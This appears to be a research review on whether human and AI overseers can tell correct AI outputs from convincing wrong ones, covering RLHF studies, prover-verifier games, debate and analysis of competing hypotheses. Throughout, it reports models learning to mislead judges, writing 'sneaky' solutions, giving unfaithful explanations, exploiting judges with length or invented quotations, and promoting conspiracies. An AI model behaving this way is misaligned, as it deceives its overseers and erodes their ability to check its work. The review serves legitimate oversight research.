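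When models answered questions, their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after training and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Typicality could explain that result, but it doesn't explain the results for programs. After training, wrong programs looked less like good code because they were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. They misled the students because they often passed all of the students' own tests, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. Passing a few simple tests had been decent evidence that a program was correct, but training on simple tests made it weaker evidence. Approval training can therefore make a check less diagnostic even when the output looks less typical.

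### The dispute over that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model rarely received enough of the story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them off after fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward models could not check its answers, it could learn little except how to sound correct.

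Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real overseers often cannot read everything either. That is true of some overseers, but the limits mean that the experiment shows what training can do when the reward barely depends on correctness, which is close to assuming the third step of the argument. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

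Their own result is the best example here of approval training improving answers. But they did not repeat the study with human judges, so nobody knows the answer to the main question, whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also did not retrain the programming model, where shortening affected about a third of the problems.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of approval. Accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

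### Explanations that leave out the real reason

A reward model that scores only the finished text can't detect what led to the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested how this affects faithfulness. They gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems along with solved examples that included the solution to the problem itself, and told it not to use the solutions. In a second task, the model filled in a missing "his" or "her" and had to avoid stereotypes about professions.

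The researchers tested whether the model had used the forbidden information by removing it and asking again. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not mention using the information but the answer was correct (or stereotyped) only when the information was there. In the study, which had no human participants, reward models then ranked the model's responses, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the highest-ranked ones.

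| Training | Unfaithful, maths | Unfaithful, professions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| First reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Second reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| First reward model, with disclosure | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| Second reward model, with disclosure | 23.6% | 12.3% |

Preference training clearly made explanations less faithful in only one of these four cases. When the researchers sampled 16 responses and took the majority answer, the share of unfaithful explanations in the maths task rose from 27% to 34% with either reward model. In the professions task, it rose from 14% to 25% with the second reward model but fell to 10% with the first. So whether approval training makes explanations more or less faithful can depend on the reward model.

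In the maths task, only 2.7% of the untrained model's explanations included an admission that it had used the solution. When the researchers used the second reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, that share fell to 1.7%. A missing admission was therefore almost no evidence of honest working even before training, so its diagnostic value could hardly fall further.

The "disclosure" rows show a remedy. Whenever removing the forbidden information changed a correct or stereotyped answer, the researchers added a sentence to the response telling the reward model that the information had been used, so an explanation could no longer earn a high score just by leaving out this fact. This remedy and a similar version reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons. It requires knowing in advance which information to remove, so it would not catch a dependence that nobody suspected.

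### Predicting a model from its explanations

If an explanation gives the real reason for an answer, it should help someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Muslim countries seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

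On factual questions like this, people's predictions from the explanations were right about 80% of the time. Raters also scored how plausible each explanation was. Among four explanations of the answer to the same question, the correlation between plausibility and correct predictions was only 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at about 0.38, so noisy ratings cannot fully explain why plausibility had so little correlation with correct predictions.

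Chen and colleagues conclude that training on human approval may not make explanations more informative about the model. They did not train any models, but their study suggests that the explanations raters approve of were already a poor guide to the model's behaviour. However, they compared only four explanations at a time, from two related models, and these may not have differed enough to reveal a connection between approval and informativeness.

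Their 80% also has no baseline, since people might have predicted the answers nearly as well without explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the improvement directly:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects, and had other AI models predict the tested models' answers. Each model's explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, would remove 33%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides.

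Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In a dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2's answer was to let the car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve. The principle is familiar and sounds reasonable, but it had not determined the original answer.

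People benefit from explanations too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on 50 questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their predictions were more accurate with the explanation, though some of the improvement could come from thinking about the same question twice.

Approval training has evidently not made explanations useless for prediction, since the leading models in these studies have all had some form of it. But none of the studies compared the same model before and after such training, so it could still have made explanations less useful.

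Training models to explain themselves has had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two Qwen models learned to explain their behaviour, and five other models used the explanations to predict it. The trained explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. Their confident, specific claims about what would have changed the answer were often wrong. Most readers would expect a good explanation to make such claims, so the explanations seem typical but not diagnostic, though the study did not measure typicality.

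In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model's chain of thought only if it helped another model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In some tests, they asked a question with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and then without it. The model earned the reward by acknowledging the hint's influence when the hint had changed its answer, and by not claiming any influence when it hadn't. A convincing but false explanation would usually earn no reward.

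The training raised the predictor's score by 35 points. The score combines how often the predictor detected a hint's influence with how often it correctly found none. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on more general variations of the questions, and the improvement did not extend to hints that argued against an answer. The training also allowed the model to keep deferring to professors, as long as it disclosed doing so.

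### Training for checkability

An explanation can also help an overseer check the answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They wanted the verifier to accept every correct solution from the helpful model and reject every wrong one, including solutions written to fool it. In signal detection terms, that is a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero.

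In each round of training, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger model then learned to write solutions that the verifier scored highly, earning rewards for correct ones in a helpful role and for wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. The next verifier learned from both kinds, so a feature that appeared equally in both would no longer earn a high score. This directly addresses the third step of the argument, because it rewards features that are hard to reproduce in wrong solutions.

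As training went on, human judges, who had 45 seconds per solution, became faster and more accurate on the helpful solutions. They became less accurate on the sneaky ones, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The same training therefore helps an overseer only if the system in use is playing the helpful role.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for being convincing, which is close to ordinary approval training with an AI judge. They stopped each round when the model's accuracy fell below 20%. The model generally took longer to exploit verifiers that had learned from earlier rounds' solutions, so a judge who keeps relearning how to tell right solutions from wrong ones can at least slow the loss of accuracy. In another flawed pilot study, human judges did not become clearly better or worse at judging these solutions.

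Rewarding only correct final answers made the model very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and human judges became slower and less accurate at checking them. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that rewarding correctness made wrong answers less misleading, but their judges had minutes instead of seconds, and the tasks were different. A reward for correctness does not encourage a model to deceive readers or to write clearly.

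The checkable solutions were less accurate than those from training on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does this with a translator model and reports solutions that look clearer and are no less accurate, but nobody has yet tested them on human judges. The method also relies on known answers during training, which long summaries and open-ended research seldom have.

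## Whether debate directs judges to evidence that discriminates

Debate relies on an opponent to expose the flaws in an answer and, unlike prover-verifier training, does not depend on known answers. Irving and colleagues proposed it for questions that people cannot judge without help.

### What an opponent can add

Feature T, the clear layout and usual vocabulary, appears in 95% of explanations of correct programs. Suppose the developer knows this figure but doesn't know how often T appears in explanations of wrong programs. If every percentage seems equally likely, the developer should use the average, 50%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.9, and finding T raises the developer's confidence in the program from 50% to 66%. The true figure for wrong programs is 90%, and a developer who knew this would raise their confidence only to 51%.

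Most people in the pseudodiagnosticity task did not ask for the matching figure for the other hypothesis. An AI system arguing for its own program has no reason to provide the equivalent evidence, but an opponent in a debate does. The opponent could show the developer a few wrong programs whose explanations are just as tidy.

Debate may direct judges to diagnostic evidence. A judge who knows only how common a feature is among correct answers is missing half of the likelihood ratio, and an opponent gains by showing how common the feature is among incorrect answers. Irving and colleagues write about lies and refutations, so the link to likelihood ratios is an interpretation of their proposal. Debate experiments have mostly measured how accurate judges are rather than how diagnostic their evidence is.

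Learning how common T is among wrong programs would keep the developer from being falsely reassured, but it would not help the developer tell wrong programs from correct ones. An opponent could truthfully make the same point about a correct program, and the developer would end at 51% both times. The point would shift the developer's decision criterion without raising discriminability. To raise it, the opponent has to mention something that differs between correct and wrong programs, such as an employee whose pay the program miscalculates.

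Suppose an opponent finds such an employee for 80% of wrong programs, and the developer checks every alleged mistake by hand. A confirmed mistake proves the program wrong. A failed search is evidence that the program is correct, because it happens with every correct program and only 20% of wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 5, which raises the developer's confidence in the program from 50% to 83%. In the original version of debate, as Michael and colleagues describe it, a debater's inability to refute an argument could count as reliable proof of the other side's position. That is right only if the opponent finds every flaw. If the opponent invents a mistake whenever it can't find a real one, and the developer doesn't check, every program attracts an objection, so the objection has a likelihood ratio of 1.

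The argument therefore assumes that the opponent finds the gap or flaw, that the judge recognises that it matters, and that the side with the true answer has more diagnostic evidence.

In economics, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers decisions that depend on information from people with a stake in the outcome. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom*, adversarial litigation leads to the truth if the parties are equally well informed and both have access to verifiable evidence. Two copies of the same AI model are about equally well informed, but verifiable evidence is harder to guarantee. For example, a developer can recalculate one employee's pay but may have no way to check a claim about how payroll experts usually read a clause.

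### Narrowing a dispute to something the judge can check

In their main theoretical argument, Irving and colleagues show how a weak judge could settle a very large question. For example, one debater states how many prime numbers are below a million, and must also state how many of them are in the lower half of that range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

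The judge's one small check is enough to decide whether the whole count is right, because a debater who started with the right total could always have defended it. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an extremely long time to solve directly.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that perfect play in the original framework relied on an honest debater who could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. They designed new versions in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest debater can use exponentially many. In practice, a debater may still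 face an obfuscated argument, a long argument that they suspect is wrong without being able to say where. Michael and colleagues left it to future work on harder questions to measure how often such arguments hinder debate.

In Irving and colleagues' one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing real pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four, so the players' choices exposed pixels that distinguished the true digit from the false one.

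Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, is easy to pass off as an 8 because most of its ink is where an 8 would also have ink. The most diagnostic evidence against an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The honest player had a reason to reveal such a spot, but the rules allowed players to reveal only pixels with ink.

Many real questions can't be settled by checking one pixel or one number. If a conclusion rests on ten weak pieces of evidence, refuting one of them should lower the judge's confidence only slightly, whereas a single refutation decides the prime-number debate. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They also warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

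### Human judges

In two early studies, both from 2022, human debaters argued for one or two turns about a long passage, and judges' accuracy did not significantly improve. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues later had more success with debaters who could quote from a passage that the judge had not read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of it came from debaters finding the right quotation. In a 2024 study by Kenton and others, AI judges had the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

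Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on subjects few of them knew much about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Other groups questioned a single consultant instead, discussed their answers with one another, or answered a related question after the debate.

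| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Of the three changes, only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

This result favors debate, but the comparison with consultancy is less clear than it looks. The debate group, by chance, started well below 50%, so anything that made people abandon their first answers would have improved their accuracy. Random guessing after reading would have produced 8.7 of the 16.3 points they gained. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so random guessing would not have helped them. After the sessions, the two groups were 9 points apart. The percentages imply about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, so the gap could be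 due to chance.

People's confidence after a debate was some guide to whether their judgments were right. Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with the people who went on to discuss their answers. In this combined group, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. High confidence therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favour of the judgment being right.

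Liu and colleagues tested whether debate judges respond to things that should not matter. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one AI debater accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. Without changing the facts of the story, they rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: returning to information introduced early on, adding jargon, using fallacies, or adding length. Each of 369 people read one debate and judged who was guilty.

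On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four kinds of change ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Longer arguments had the largest estimated effect, but they also included an extra supporting reason, which may account for some of it.

Liu and colleagues had also screened the altered debates, keeping only those that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it, and rewriting the rest. The result shows that such devices can sway people in a debate, but it probably overstates how much an average piece of jargon or padding would sway them.

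Speaking order seemed to matter more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, with the culprit's accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could partly reflect which stories were easier. Carro, Mester and colleagues' (2025) *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an earlier experiment on subjective questions, found the opposite tendency in an AI judge. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models.

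Some people did attend to better evidence. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. Motive is often poor evidence in a detective story because several suspects have one, while a physical clue may fit only the culprit. But people chose what to mention after reaching a verdict, so the difference does not show that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help.

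### Why both findings can be true

Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared altered debates with unaltered ones. A debate can give judges useful evidence and still leave them open to irrelevant influences.

As a rough illustration, suppose the 8.6-point shift applied to the debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where people were right 57.6% of the time. Accuracy would rise to about 66% if only the true side used the devices, and fall to 49%, about the same as with consultancy, if only the false side did. If both sides used them equally well, the effects might cancel out.

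The important question for oversight is therefore whether the debater on the false side uses such devices more. A debater who can point to a checkable mistake needs jargon less than one who cannot, so the two sides may not keep using these devices equally. Liu and colleagues instructed their debaters to use them and did not test whether debaters would learn to do so through training.

### Several judges

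Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might correct for the biases of one. This works well when judges make independent mistakes. If each of three judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

so three judges who are each right 63% of the time reach the right verdict 69% of the time. But if something misleads all the judges in the same way, voting makes matters worse. Three judges who are each right 41% of the time reach the right verdict only 37% of the time. Suppose half the debates are of each kind, as with Liu and colleagues' two speaking orders. The average accuracy would then rise only from 52% to 53%.

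Konstantinos Voudouris and two co-authors argued on theoretical grounds in 2026 that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that a varied panel of judges may reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues set out to test this argument.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weighted voting was the most accurate procedure they tested with people, but most of the gain came from the debates. Individual judges in the same pool were already right 61% of the time, so voting added only about 1 point, and weighting by confidence added about 4. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

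AI judges that resemble one another can talk each other out of correct answers. Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to hold a true belief about the general topic and others a false one, and had them discuss each debate. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and an incorrect one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different made-up backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from mixing models.

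### AI judges

Elasky and colleagues gave AI judges programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debate, another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed and why. The judge could already see the problem and the answer, so the critic's job was to help check them rather than reveal hidden facts.

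The researchers scored judges by averaging how well they identified correct answers and how well they identified wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked it out for themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked claims: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
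| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairings. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. Judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often under debate than under consultancy, and rejected correct answers about as often. Debate therefore improved their discriminability, whereas a plain explanation in Cai and colleagues' experiment mainly made AI judges more lenient.

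The critics helped by supplying evidence that was easy to check and impossible to find if the answer was correct. In the programming problems, a critic could name an input for which the program gave the wrong output. In the puzzles, it could point out a grid that did not fit the proposed rule. Both are like the employee whose pay the holiday-pay program miscalculates.

In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and summarised the criticism as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. This fits the premises of the argument for debate, but five pairings are too few to establish it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings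 and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The successful pairings also used the more capable models.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the rebuttals. In the programming tasks, giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap either. This suggests that judges benefited mainly from an independent check and did not need a long debate. These critics were free to agree with the answer, and most of their mistakes were accepting bad answers. A critic rewarded for winning has more reason to invent objections.

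Carro and colleagues' results for AI judges were more mixed. When the judges were not instructed to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite significant, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be persuaded to abandon correct answers. The small model's accuracy more likely fell because it could not evaluate the arguments.

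### Training with debate

In Kenton and colleagues' study of maths problems, a model quickly learned to exploit the errors of an AI judge that saw only the solution. The judge became worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones as training went on, and the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy reached 74.7% and did not fall afterwards. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

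The stability matters more than the 2 extra points. Without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably keep training past that point.

The benefit depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote increasingly long statements and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed, for example by making up quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. An additional rebuttal made this weaker judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think that without some limit on the players, debate training will probably teach them to exploit the judge. They also describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solutions more accurate but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

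### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Debate needs more than a reliable opponent and a careful judge if false answers can be supported by equally good evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four experiments each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model that argued for or against it. A fact-check of the theories in the first three experiments found that 91% were false and 2% were true. The table shows how far people's belief moved in the intended direction, on a scale from 0 to 100.

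| Model | Arguing for the conspiracy | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The truth had no consistent advantage on average when models were free to lie. (GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.) In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84, so an argument's apparent strength did not indicate that its conclusion was true.

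Very large changes of mind were more informative. In the same experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the conspiracy, compared with 7% when it argued for it. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favour of the AI having argued against the conspiracy, which was nearly always the correct side.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracies by about two thirds and left its ability to refute them much the same. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which it refused or ended up arguing against the conspiracy. But even when it argued for the conspiracy, it was less persuasive than without the accuracy instruction. This supports the idea that the true side has better evidence, as long as neither side can make evidence up.

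Accurate claims can still mislead. When Costello and colleagues looked only at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for conspiracies still raised belief by 5 to 12 points. One participant was unsure whether the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people. Aircraft do leave long white trails, but condensation causes them whether or not anyone is spraying chemicals, so the trails are not evidence of a plot. Fact-checking the statement about trails would not expose this problem, but an opponent could expose it by pointing out that the trails would be there anyway. Pointing out that wrong programs have tidy explanations helps a judge in the same way.

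No opponent answered the AI in these experiments, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie could be true even if unanswered lies are very persuasive. The corrections after the conversations are better evidence for their claim. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy learned that the AI had misled them and had a second conversation in which its false claims were rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, corrections again reversed the effect of arguments for conspiracies but did not undo the effect of arguments against them.

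However, these participants knew which conversation was the correction. A judge in a debate hears each side accuse the other of misleading and has to work out which accusation is true.

Carro and colleagues (2025) tested the premise another way, by asking whether models argue better for what they believe. They asked four models moral dilemmas and other subjective questions several times, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. In debates on these questions, an AI judge found all four models more persuasive when they defended their own opinions. The researchers count this as support for the claim that lying is harder, where lying means arguing for something the speaker does not believe. But the judge usually chose the same side of a question whichever model defended it. If the judge's opinions resembled the debaters', the debaters would have won more often when defending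 their own opinions, even without arguing better.

When a different AI model compared single arguments without knowing which ones matched the writer's opinion, it preferred the ones that didn't match. It judged them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence and give more examples.

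## Methods for getting overseers to compare hypotheses

Unlike the judge of a debate, an overseer working alone has to think of the alternative hypothesis, unless the task is designed to make it obvious. Several methods are meant to get overseers to consider how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the answer were wrong.

### Considering the opposite

The easiest method is to give overseers an instruction. In 1984 the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston told people to imagine how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) report in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* that this made people less inclined to discount evidence that conflicted with their beliefs. The developer could ask whether the explanation of the part-time rule would have seemed just as good if it had defended a different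 rule. If so, the explanation's persuasiveness is no reason to believe the rule.

This helps people who already favour one answer to treat both sides by the same standard. They still don't learn from it how often wrong programs come with explanations like this one, and the experiment did not measure discriminability. A related method is to state both possibilities in the question, as in "How likely is the program to be correct rather than wrong?" Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which people judged probabilities more accurately when the question did this. This takes almost no effort, so it is probably worth doing.

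### Scoring evidence against every hypothesis

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer designed to protect analysts from confirmation bias. The analyst draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then removes evidence that does not discriminate between the hypotheses, counts only the items inconsistent with each one, and treats the hypothesis with the fewest as the most likely.

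Here is a small matrix for the holiday-pay program. The percentages are invented, and an analyst would not normally have them, but we can use them to check the method's answer.

| Evidence | Program is correct | Honest mistake | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear layout | Consistent (95%) | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) |
| The system's own tests pass | Consistent (98%) | Consistent (70%) | Consistent (98%) |
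| The system's example matches the developer's figure | Consistent (60%) | Inconsistent (4%) | Consistent (54%) |
| Inconsistent items | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With this method, the developer can set aside the clear layout because it is consistent with every hypothesis. The developer can also see that a correct program and a deception explain the evidence equally well, and so look next for something a deceiver could not easily supply, such as the right pay for an employee whom the developer chooses.

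But the matrix leaves out base rates. Suppose that half of the system's programs are correct and that 2% of the wrong ones are deceptive. If the three items are independent, the program is 94% likely to be correct and 2% likely to be a deception, although ACH ties the two. If only 1% of programs are correct, an honest mistake is the most likely explanation, at 62%, although ACH ranks it last.

Dhami and colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, first had half a day's training in the method. All 50 then used 12 facts about a captured man, such as the language he spoke, to judge which of four tribes he belonged to. They could see how common each fact was in each tribe, and that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population.

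| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Took diagnosticity into account | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training got analysts to think about diagnosticity but did not make them better at choosing the right tribe, perhaps partly because of the base rates. The right tribe made up 30% of the population and had a probability of 46%, while the smallest tribe had a probability of 8%. Dividing each probability by the tribe's share of the population gives about 1.5 and 1.6, so the evidence alone favoured the two tribes about equally. Analysts who ignored the base rates therefore had little reason to choose one over the other.

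The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. It also tested ACH as people use it in practice. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts counted just the inconsistent evidence, as the method requires, and 9 reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix.

Other results are no more encouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that the probabilities the ACH group assigned in the same experiment were less coherent and marginally less accurate. Whitesmith's 2019 experiment with the version of ACH taught to UK analysts found no significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to give evidence more or less weight depending on when it arrives. An earlier experiment with 24 people found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of analysis.

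In the version of the method in the UK Ministry of Defence's manual, analysts ask, "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would this evidence be?" They score the answer from 0 to 4 and add up the scores for each hypothesis. The question is very nearly the right one, but the scoring loses much of the information in the answer because any probability under 10% scores 0. An explanation that points out a real contradiction in the company's policy has a probability of 2% if the program is correct and 0.1% if it is wrong, so it would score 0 under both hypotheses despite its likelihood ratio of 20.

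### Explanations for and against each answer

If people are bad at filling in the matrix, perhaps the AI system should do it for them. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) proposed explanations that list how strongly each feature of a case counts for or against a given answer, measured by Good's weight of evidence (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio).

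*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues that for important decisions the system should often give no recommendation. In Miller's "evaluative AI", the person proposes an answer, and the system supplies the evidence for and against it. Ordinary explanations supply only the evidence for the system's answer and against the alternatives.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. A statistical model had learned from past sales how common each feature, such as the house's age, was in each price range. One group saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. The other two groups saw no prediction. One of them saw the same evidence as the first group, and the other saw the weight of evidence for all three price ranges. The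 model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. The values of d' (discriminability) and c (the decision criterion) can be calculated from the percentages.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| Its evidence only | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.61 | −0.39 |

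Hiding the prediction made people less likely to agree with the model whether or not it was right. Showing the evidence for every option doubled d' compared with the usual kind of explanation, which is one of the clearer signs that comparing hypotheses can improve discriminability. Showing this evidence took no extra time, as every group took about 18 minutes, but *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

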